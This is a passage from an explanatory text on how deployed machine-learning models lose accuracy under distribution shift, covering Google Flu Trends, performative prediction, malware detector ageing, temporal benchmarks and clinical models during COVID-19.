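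Google responded to the failure by increasing the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu-related visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. Google updated the model twice more and closed the service in 2015. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, and Google's changes to its search engine may also have altered what people typed. Either would have changed the relation between searches and illness, which is concept shift.

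Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared GFT with a recency rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. They compared the two for every week with a GFT prediction, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points for the recency rule and 0.38 for GFT. In each of ten US regions, the rule's prediction was closer to the CDC's figure in most weeks. GFT's first update did not reduce its error, which was still 0.38 when the researchers excluded the weeks before the update.

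These figures use the CDC's final reports, which forecasters would not have had in time. With the initial reports, where they exist, the error was 0.27 (13% of the reported value) for the recency rule and 0.42 (20%) for GFT. The rule's lead is smaller on this fairer test, but still large. A linear regression on last week's figure, with its two parameters updated weekly, did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

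Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the rule's success partly to its having no variance, because it has no parameters to estimate. Whether that is true depends on how variance is defined, since all the noise in last week's figure carries over into the prediction. Castle argues that the rule's advantage is adaptability, not simplicity. Her view is strongly supported by another rule that Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested, which predicts the figure from the same week a year earlier. That rule is just as simple and also has no parameters, but its error was 0.73 points, almost twice GFT's.

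GFT and the recency rule also used different information. The rule received a fresh label every week, while GFT had to estimate the same quantity from searches. The searches were still useful, because combining GFT's estimates with the CDC's older reports gave better predictions than either did alone. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using recent labels when they exist, but weaker evidence against complex models that also use them. The recency rule has limits too, because its forecast is always half the true figure if an epidemic doubles every week.

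In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that results from a single time series don't support general conclusions. They also point out that very large models can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, so the number of parameters is not a reliable guide to variance. Evidence from other forecasting tasks is mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex models had 27% more error on average than simple ones, but Castle notes that a highly complex method won M4, a large forecasting competition.

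### What can make up for scarce data

Prior knowledge is the most direct remedy for chance correlations. If experienced investigators can reduce the 1,000 features to ten plausible ones, the expected number of useless features that match at least 15 of the 20 labels falls from 21 to 0.2. Knowledge can also make up for missing counterexamples. A team that knows colour is irrelevant can make every picture grey instead of collecting pictures in which colour is misleading. Both methods work only if the knowledge is correct and stays correct. An investigator who chooses features based on last year's fraud may leave out the one needed to detect a new kind.

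Regularisation, which penalises large weights or complicated rules, reduces variance and so makes chance correlations less harmful. It can make a shortcut more harmful, as Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for linear regression with a ridge penalty, a multiple λ of the sum of squared weights. The reason is visible with two features. Let the outcome equal a lasting feature plus noise, and let a second feature have no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Both have variance 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression gives them weights of 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1, the weights are

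lasting feature: (1 + λ − 0.9²) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.9²) = 0.725

shortcut: 0.9λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.9²) = 0.225.

A penalty on the sum of squared weights is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight, so it moves some of the weight to the shortcut. With limited data, some penalty usually improves the held-out score because it lowers variance. Bombari and Mondelli showed that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the shortcut. A team that tunes regularisation on ordinary held-out data can therefore improve accuracy in the current environment while making the model more likely to fail when that environment changes.

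This result does not apply to every use of regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups more weight, a stronger penalty improved large models' worst-group accuracy but somewhat lowered their average accuracy. A strong penalty makes the rare cases harder to memorise, and the weights then make errors on them count more in training. But a team using this method has to know which groups to weight.

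Data from another source can help if that source is similar enough. Suppose 6 of a company's first 20 alerts of a new type were frauds. The company estimates a fraud rate of 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. A competitor's figure based on thousands of alerts would be a better guess if the true rates at the two companies differ by less than about 10 points. Once the company has 2,000 alerts of its own, its standard error falls to about 1 point, and the competitor's figure is useful only if the true rates differ by less than that.

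Ben Taieb and Taylor recommend borrowing on a larger scale, by training one model on many related time series, such as flu figures from different regions. Such a model can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that this is worth testing in unstable conditions, but doubt that better control of overfitting can protect a model from unexpected shocks. Reducing 50 million search terms to 45 had not protected GFT. Regions that have already had a summer epidemic could help prepare a model for one elsewhere, but regions with the same winter pattern would only make it more certain of that pattern. (A pretrained model is another form of borrowed data, subject to a similar condition.)

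*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one labelled source and some unlabelled target inputs. It draws repeated random samples from the source, estimates the relation between inputs and outcomes in each, and trains a classifier for the worst mixture of those relations within a set range. In the paper's tests, it did better than existing methods, especially when target inputs were very scarce. The approach makes sense if the target contains the same kinds of case as the source in different proportions. If five of 100 source cases are exceptions, about 8% of random samples of 20 will contain three or more, and so resemble an environment where exceptions are common. But if the 100 cases include no exceptions, none of the samples will either.

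## When people respond to the model

Sometimes a model causes its environment to change, because people act on its predictions or change their behaviour to influence them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the applicant's real risk. The paper calls such predictions performative.

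### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use that model. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case, with its input and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. ERM doesn't minimise this, because its training data come from a time when a different model, or none, was in use. A team that retrains finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), deploys them, collects data from the new distribution and starts again.

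A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, meaning a model's risk on the data it would itself produce.

Suppose a music service forecasts each new song's first-week plays and gives more promotion to songs with higher forecasts. Its simple model predicts the same number, θ thousand, for every song. Songs average 10 thousand plays without promotion, and each thousand plays in the forecast adds ε thousand, so the mean outcome is 10 + εθ thousand. Retraining with squared loss sets the next forecast to the mean outcome under the current forecast.

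If ε is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the forecasts go 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and tend to 20. A forecast of 20 is stable because it leads to a mean of 20. If ε is 1.2, the forecasts go 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing, in practice until the service has no more listeners to add. The equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ has a solution, −50, but a song can't have a negative number of plays, and retraining moves the forecasts away from that value.

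Predictions can also be self-defeating. If an app predicts a delay of θ minutes on a road, some drivers will avoid that road, so ε is negative. When ε is −0.5, the predictions go 0, 10, 5, 7.5 and settle near 6.7. When ε is −1.2, they alternate between 10 and 0, since a delay can't be negative, and the road is jammed whenever the app predicts no delay.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence, which depends on three quantities:

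- The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. They measure this movement by the cost of optimal transport, also called the earth mover's distance.
- The smoothness constant, β, is the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in the parameters or in the data.
- The strong convexity constant, γ, is the least that the gradient must change per unit change in the parameters.

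Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. If the deployed model's parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. Since the gradient changes by at least γ for every unit the parameters move, the new minimum is at most εβ/γ away from the old one. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most that ratio. For squared loss in the music example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance halves each round.

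Retraining can still converge when the condition fails, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge at any sensitivity above zero if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, as the usual loss for logistic regression is. Adding a penalty on squared weights makes that loss strongly convex. Neural networks are harder to analyse because their loss is usually not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the distribution as depending on a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

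The guarantee is weaker with small samples, because the sensitivity has to be below γ/(2β) and retraining only gets within some distance δ of the stable point. The number of cases the theorem requires in each round grows in proportion to 1/(εδ)^m, where m is the number of values that describe a case. If m is 10, halving δ takes about a thousand times as many cases, far more than a fraud team with 700 labels a week could collect.

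The stable forecast of 20 in the music example is also optimal, but only because promotion changes the mean number of plays and not the spread. The stable and optimal predictions differ in a loan example adapted from a biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' work. Half the applicants belong to a risky group, and the model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for them and 0.5 − θ for the others. Because interest rates follow the predictions, the actual default rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the model correctly predicts that 75% of the risky group will default. The optimal value is 1/3, where the model predicts 83% but only 77% default. The optimal model overstates the risk, yet its mean squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because more of the risky group default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. A bank should therefore be wary of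 treating low performative risk as its only goal.

Stable and optimal models must be close together if people respond weakly to the model. If the loss is γ-strongly convex, the distance between the parameters of any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data and ε limits how fast the data distribution changes with the model. All these results assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times, so they don't cover outside changes or people who learn from experience.

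### The Lucas critique

Economists have long known a version of this problem. Robert Lucas argued in 1976, as Ragnar Frisch had in 1938, that governments can't predict the effects of a new policy from past relationships alone, because people's decisions depend on the policy. Suppose households saved most of their past tax rebates because each was a one-time payment. A model fitted to those years would predict that they would also save most of a permanent tax cut, but people who expect the money every year can afford to spend more of it.

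The same is true of a learned model, since data collected under one model show only what happens under that model. A music service that has always forecast 0 sees a mean of 10 and has no evidence about ε. Once it has forecast 10 and seen a mean of 15, it can calculate that ε is 0.5 and forecast 20 next. This works only if the response is linear and nothing else changed between the two forecasts.

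### Opponents who avoid detection

Fraudsters and people who write malware (harmful software) benefit directly from making a model wrong. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a mild version of this, in which loan applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant who lowers a feature with weight θ by d gains θd, minus a penalty of d²/(2ε) for making the change. The best choice is d = εθ, so applicants change a feature more if the model gives it more weight. Every applicant in the simulation changes a given feature by the same amount, so a bank could cancel the effect by adding a constant to the score. Real manipulation is harder to undo because only some people manipulate their features.

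With a determined opponent, there may be no stable model. Suppose fraudsters can use either phones or laptops, and always choose whichever the fraud team checks less. If the team checks only the device used in last week's frauds, it will alternate between phones and laptops and catch nobody. If it splits its checks evenly, it can catch about half of the frauds. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which retraining alternates forever between two extremes and the optimal model lies halfway between them.

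There is evidence that malware authors adapt to detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and revise the code until no product detects it. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) mentions SoumniBot, an Android program that disguises its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Many detectors take their inputs from that file.

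### TESSERACT and the order of time

Published tests once made Android malware detection look almost solved, with F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware found). Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that many such scores came from tests that ignored time. They gathered 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors:

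| Test | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training set, but a detector in use has to classify programs from families that appeared after it was trained. The smaller training set may also explain some of the drop, since the time-ordered test used only one year of data.

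The proportion of malware in the data also affects a detector's score. Pendlebury and colleagues cite estimates that 6% to 18.8% of Android apps are malicious, but the test behind MaMaDroid's best published result used 86% malware. When they raised the share to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones, but a rule that calls every app malware would score 0.95 on the same test.

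Putting data in the correct time order doesn't guarantee a reliable result. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that covered the same years and followed TESSERACT's rules, and all five detectors scored higher on one than on the other. One cause was how the apps were dated. When Chow and colleagues used the date each app's files were created, detectors trained on 2016 data stayed accurate through 2017 and early 2018. When they used an estimated publication date, the same detectors got worse. Results also depended on the training year, so the ranking of detectors may change from one split to another.

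### How detectors have aged since

Haque and colleagues assembled over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on 2013 and 2014. These are the results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–14 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

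The share of malware missed is the most informative column, because F1 also depends on how much malware is in each year's data, which varied. Scores also differed greatly between years, so the averages don't describe a steady decline.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern, though the two studies share several researchers and an archive of apps. Its best detector using static features, which come from an app's files without running it, fell from an F1 of about 0.92 in 2014 to 0.36 for 2018–25. Retraining every month on 400 newly labelled apps gave 0.71 for the later period. Labelling that many apps is realistic, since *DRMD* (2025) cites an estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day. However, up to 10,000 new apps may reach Google's store daily.

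In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of an existing detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% in 2017 to 62% in 2021. The paper proposes a rival method, which creates an incentive to choose baselines that age badly, but the result is consistent with the others. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malicious web domains also miss more of them as the time between training and testing grows.

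Models that detect financial crime can also score lower on later data. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports that average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks illicit transactions above others, fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 in a later period. Illicit transactions also became rarer, which lowers this score even if the model's quality hasn't changed.

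### Separating evasion from ordinary turnover

These measurements combine deliberate evasion with changes that would have happened anyway. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites work that divides malware evolution into three kinds. Malware writers fix bugs and add functions, their compilers and software libraries change, and they disguise programs to escape detection. Only the disguises are a response to detectors. Harmless apps also change when developers add features or Android changes its programming interfaces. *ADAPT* (2025) associates such updates mainly with changes in P(X), and the changing behaviour of malware with changes in P(Y|X).

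Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 distribution than those of malware. Yet in Haque and colleagues' data, false alarms fell slightly while missed malware rose enormously. New harmless apps apparently looked different without looking like known malware, so they caused few errors. Chow and colleagues cite a similar finding that new malware families were the main cause of drift in one of their datasets and that harmless apps had little effect. But a new family may come from a new criminal group with a different aim, so its appearance doesn't prove evasion.

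*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset that allows a more direct comparison. It has 52 weeks of training files, 12 later weeks for testing, and a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector released with the dataset found 94.5% of malware in the later weeks, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but did substantially worse on the challenge set. This suggests that a few weeks of ordinary change reduced detection much less than evasive files did. However, the challenge files were selected because other detectors had missed them, and some may have been new without being designed to evade detection.

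A test on real malware can't rule out evasion as a cause of a detector's decay. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with a separate track for decay due to the "natural evolution" of software. The track tests detectors on apps from 2020 to 2022, but any malware from those years may already include changes its developers made in response to earlier detectors.

Evasion can also work against newly trained models. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods, while the best score from any retrained model fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The unchanged model scored about 0.9 times as high as the best retrained model at both the start and the end, so most of the loss came from the task getting harder. Better evasion may be the reason, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. The fraud rate also fell from 3.49%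 to 3.13% during the steepest part of the decline, which could have lowered F1 by about a tenth at most.

Timing can provide better evidence. If fraudsters are responding to the model, the features with the largest weights should change soon after deployment, mostly among fraudulent payments. A new phone or a change in shopping habits should affect honest customers too, whatever the model's weights. A team that finds signs of evasion can no longer treat the drift rate as a fixed property of its environment, because each new model may prompt another change.

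## How fast deployed models lose accuracy

Unlike malware and fraud detectors, most deployed models have no opponents trying to defeat them, but their environments still change as clothes go out of fashion, hospitals adopt new treatments and news topics shift. The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task, the years chosen and the standard of comparison.

### Splitting the data by date

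*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) set the protocol that later studies have built on. The protocol trains a model on data from before a chosen date and tests it on data from after that date. To measure in-distribution accuracy, it also holds out 10% of the data from each training period (20% for two medical tasks). A second version trains a model at every point in time and tests it on the next few periods, which is closer to what a company does when it keeps updating its model.

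The benchmark has six tasks. Two use pictures: telling a student's sex from an American high-school yearbook portrait, and identifying land use from a satellite image. Two use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, or return within 15 days of leaving. The last two are sorting news headlines by subject and sorting research preprints by field. These are the results for ERM, with a control in the last column for which the training data came from all periods, including the later ones:

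| Task | In-distribution | Later data | Later data, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Return to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| News headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Research preprints | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

For deaths, the score is the AUC, the probability that the model predicted a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. Random guessing scores 50%.

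Scores fall by an average of 11.5 points across the six tasks, or about 15% of the in-distribution score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which is larger than either figure.

Training on all periods, as a control, helps to show whether the later data were simply harder. On five of the tasks it recovered most or all of the loss, so the original models had mainly been out of date. The exception was predicting returns to hospital, where adding later training data lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder data did not cause the drop on any task, but the control doesn't support this for hospital returns, where scores also varied by several points between training runs.

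The benchmark can't show how often models decay, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which models got substantially and gradually worse. They left out a rainfall dataset because a model trained on earlier months was 46.1% accurate on later ones, almost as good as the 47.6% from training on all months. They also left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because performance dropped too suddenly. The correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.36 for a model trained on earlier years and 0.72 for one trained on all years.

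### Testing every year against every other

A single split date gives a single estimate, which may depend on the date. *Drift Happens* (July 2026), by Robin Holzinger and Riccardo Colletti, instead divides the timeline into periods and trains a separate model on all the data up to the end of each one. It then tests each model on every period, which fills a matrix with one row per training cutoff and one column per test period. The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where the test period is the last one in training. The future score is the average of all entries where the test period comes after the training cutoff, and decay is the difference between the two scores.

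Their longest test used 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, divided into 104 yearly slices. Holzinger and Colletti trained twelve networks from scratch. They also took nine pretrained encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, and froze them so that only a simple classifier on top learned from the portraits. These are some of the results, averaged over five random seeds:

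| Model | In-distribution | Later years | Decay (points) | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Medium convolutional network | 92% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Small plain network | 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 80% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| ViT-S16, frozen | 72% | 61.8% | 10.4 | 47% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 66% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

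A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, whereas a plain network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. (One sentence of the paper gives 62.3% as the plain network's starting accuracy, but in the results table this is its score on later years.) The nine frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks best at exploiting the details of a period lose accuracy fastest when those details change. As evidence, they mapped the pixels that most influenced each network's predictions. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network's most influential pixels narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes, while the plain network's stayed spread over the whole frame, including the background.

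The study is descriptive and doesn't isolate the cues responsible. The types of network also differed in size, and the smallest versions of three types decayed less than the larger versions, so size may explain part of the difference.

The comparison also favours models that start with low accuracy. About half the portraits show each sex, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and a model that starts at 69% has only 19 points to lose. The last column of the table shows each model's decay divided by its starting advantage over guessing. By this measure, the two convolutional networks lost slightly less than the small plain network and less than eight of the nine frozen encoders. They were also still the most accurate on later years, so a team that cares about accuracy after deployment would have no reason to choose the plain network for its slower decay.

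The results also depend on when training stopped. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost the most accuracy, an average of 21.4 points, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks. Among models trained up to 1978, 18 of the 21 were more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978. The large convolutional network's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.4%. Portraits from the 1970s seem to have been unusually hard to classify, perhaps because men and women had more similar hairstyles. The overall averages also include models trained only on the earliest years, which were no better than guessing on later portraits and had little accuracy to lose.

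The same problem affects Holzinger and Colletti's finding that all the models end up close to guessing as the gap between training and testing grows. With 104 slices, a gap of 90 is possible only for models trained on the first 14 slices or fewer, and those models had few portraits to learn from.

A second task was to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. A recurrent network, which reads words in order, started with a squared error of 0.68 and averaged 0.80 on later reviews. A network that ignored word order went from 0.76 to 0.83. Its error rose less, but the recurrent network was still more accurate. The paper reports averages for each type of network at four training cutoffs, and the recurrent network was less accurate only at the earliest, when the models had been trained on half a year of reviews.

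Losses were smaller on the third task, which was to assign preprints from 2000 to 2025 to seven fields. Most models started with an AUC of 96% to 98% and lost about 3 points, although two frozen encoders lost 6.5 and 7.3. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the fields were easy to recognise from topics that the encoders already represented well. The networks trained for this task all used features from RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019, so a model "trained up to 2008" could benefit from more recent text, which a real model from 2008 could not. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points on the preprint task in Wild-Time, which used the same archive but had 172 fields and only the titles as input.

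### Old models and harder data

To separate the two causes of a falling score, an outdated model and harder data, Iovine and colleagues use the ratio described at the start, the old model's accuracy divided by a new model's. They add three summary measures:

- The stability horizon is the longest gap between training and use at which the ratio is still at or above a chosen tolerance.
- The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods, divided by the average accuracy of models trained in those periods.
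- The drift horizon is the number of periods until the old model's departures from its starting accuracy add up to more than a threshold λ. Each period adds |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε to a running total that can't fall below zero, where A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained in period t, and ε is an allowance for random variation.

Suppose a model scores 90% in its first year and 80%, 75% and 70% in the next three, while new models trained in those three years score 85%, 84% and 82%. Dividing the old model's three-year total by the new models' total gives an adaptation score of 225/251, or 0.90. The yearly ratios are 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85, so with a tolerance of 0.9 the stability horizon is one year. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15, the running total is 0.08 after one year and 0.21 after two, when it first exceeds λ, so the drift horizon is two years.

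Iovine and colleagues applied these measures to two of the tasks in Wild-Time. On the yearbook portraits, one method around 1970 was about 99% accurate in distribution but 77% accurate on later years. Its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that models trained on those later years averaged about 86%. On these figures, about 13 points of the 22-point drop came from the later portraits being harder, and about 9 came from the model being out of date.

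This seems to conflict with the control in Wild-Time, where a model trained on all periods reached 94.6% on portraits from after 1970. One reason may be that the hardest portraits came soon after 1970, while the control averages over several decades. The ratio also depends on the new model, which by definition is trained on the target year, and there are only about 400 portraits per year on average. A model trained on so few examples may be much less accurate than the best possible model, which would make the portraits look harder than they are.

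On satellite images, with a generous tolerance of 0.6, the average stability horizon ranged from 1.7 to 5.1 years across methods. The drift horizon was about six years for every method, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. But the test covered only six years, and they recorded a 7 whenever a model never crossed the threshold. For the one method whose yearly values they list, eight of the ten values are 7, so the average of 6.4 mostly reflects the length of the test. The drift horizon also doesn't separate the two causes, because it compares the model with its own starting accuracy, and it counts improvements as drift.

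The stability horizon can mislead when drift recurs. A shopping model trained in December may fail all summer and recover the next December. Its horizon would be at least twelve months, because the horizon is defined as the longest gap at which the ratio is acceptable.

For AUC, a simple ratio also understates the loss, because guessing already scores 0.5. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical models, defines an "aging effect" that corrects for this. It compares a model trained Δ years earlier with one trained in the target year t, and averages the following quantity over the available years:

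(AUC_t − AUC_{t−Δ}) / (AUC_t − 0.5).

If guessing scores 0.50, the new model 0.80 and the old one 0.70, the old model's score is 88% of the new one's, but its advantage over guessing is a third smaller.

### The 91% figure

The widely repeated figure that 91% of machine learning models get worse with time comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues' *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They paired each of four types of model (penalised linear regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks) with each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at US airports, eleven covered next-day stock prices, four covered delays for hospital patients, and two covered the weather in Basel.

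For each simulated deployment, Vela and colleagues chose a random date, trained a model on data from the year before that date, and tested it after a random delay. They then divided the mean squared error after the delay by the error at the time of training. They included only models that predicted well at first and datasets whose outcomes showed no abrupt changes.

They report that 91% of the pairs degraded, but give no numerical criterion for degradation. A limit of twice the original error appears only in a separate chart, which shows how likely models were to stay below that limit on two sample datasets. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show how much worse a typical model became, or that 91% of the models became unusable.

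Models lost accuracy in several ways. Some errors rose slowly, while others stayed level for a long time and then rose abruptly. On one weather dataset, the linear model stayed accurate for years, but the neural network began to fail after about one year. For other combinations of model and dataset, the median error changed little while the gap between good and bad outcomes widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. Errors could also follow the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger yearly cycle of errors, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year.

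A fixed model's expected error can rise only if the distribution of cases changes, so this ageing depends on drift. Vela and colleagues argue instead that it is separate from drift and that its true causes lie in the models. The weather example shows that the choice of model matters, but choosing datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome doesn't rule out gradual changes, or changes in the inputs.

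The stock prices may also exaggerate the ageing. If a share doubles in price and a model's percentage errors stay the same, the model's squared error in dollars quadruples. Tree models also can't predict prices above the range in their training data. Stocks account for 44 of the 128 pairs and airports for another 60. Models of flight delays at different airports are likely to age in similar ways, so the study provides much less independent evidence than 128 unrelated pairs would.

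### Surgery during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic changed many environments within weeks. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) studied models that predict, before an operation, whether a patient will die. The researchers trained the models on data from a university hospital in Munich, which had 107,468 cases between June 2014 and March 2020, and held out some of those cases for testing.

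In the first wave, the hospital postponed planned operations. The share of emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8%, and patients were older and sicker on average. The AUC of a boosted-tree model changed as follows, without any retraining:

| Period | Patients | Deaths | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 (0.941–0.962) |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 (0.871–0.957) |
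| June–September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 (0.909–0.953) |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 (0.929–0.959) |
| June–October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 (0.927–0.961) |

(The first row's patient and death counts cover the whole period, but its AUC comes from held-out patients.) The model seems to have lost accuracy suddenly and then recovered as the mix of patients partly returned to normal. But the first wave had only 22 deaths, so the intervals overlap and chance could explain the drop in AUC.

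The rise in false alarms is clearer. At the same cutoff for flagging patients, the model wrongly flagged 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% in the first wave, and the intervals for these rates don't overlap. A covariate shift towards sicker patients would raise the false alarm rate even if the risk for each type of patient stayed the same, because more survivors would have a predicted risk above the cutoff.

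The AUC of a neural network trained on the same patients changed less regularly, going from 0.942 to 0.914 in the first wave, then to 0.907, 0.958 and 0.899. Comparison with a new model can't show whether either model was brittle in the first wave, because 22 deaths were too few to train a good replacement. Adding the first-wave patients to the training data did not improve the AUC of either type of model in any later period.

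A sudden shock can also add to slower drift. To separate the two, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* compares two pairs of years for an algorithm used by the US Veterans Health Administration. The change from 2016 to 2018 covers the slow drift before the pandemic, and the change from 2019 to 2020 covers the pandemic's first effects.

### Models that kept their accuracy

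Some models have stayed accurate through substantial changes. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital tool that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are tests for microbes in the blood. From October 2021 to September 2022, its average AUC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests. Statistical checks found no sign of drift, although the hospital repeatedly changed its treatment rules and the patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The tool may have stayed accurate because the relation between its inputs and blood infections changed little. The average AUC could still hide a loss of accuracy among the COVID-19 patients if they were a small share of the total.

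*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* tested a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 while hospitals were using it. The tool's AUC was 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 in four successive periods, the last ending in March 2021. There was no downward trend, but the uncertainty intervals were wide (0.63 to 0.75 in the first period and 0.65 to 0.83 in the last), so the study could have missed a moderate decline. The tool also had less accuracy to lose than one that starts with an AUC of 0.95.

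## Why the failure is noticed late

Researchers can measure a model's decay because they have labels for every period. Until outcomes arrive, a team using a model has only the inputs and the model's predictions, which can look normal even while the model is failing. A fitted model applies a fixed formula to any input, so a fraud model returns a probability for a payment unlike any in its training data, just as it does for a familiar one.

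### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, can rise rather than fall on unfamiliar inputs. The two fraud networks described earlier were trained on payments of up to $500, and their scores move in opposite directions above that limit. At $500, both give a 98% chance that the payment is genuine. At $3,000, the first gives a 99.8% chance that it is fraudulent, while the second gives a chance of over 99.99% that it is genuine. At least one of them is badly wrong, yet both are more confident than they were at $500.

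*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is a general property of ReLU networks. If you multiply all of an input's features by a growing factor, each class's score eventually changes in a straight line. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, one score's lead over the others then grows without limit, so its probability tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting input. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce confidence, but the probability still tends to 1, only more slowly.

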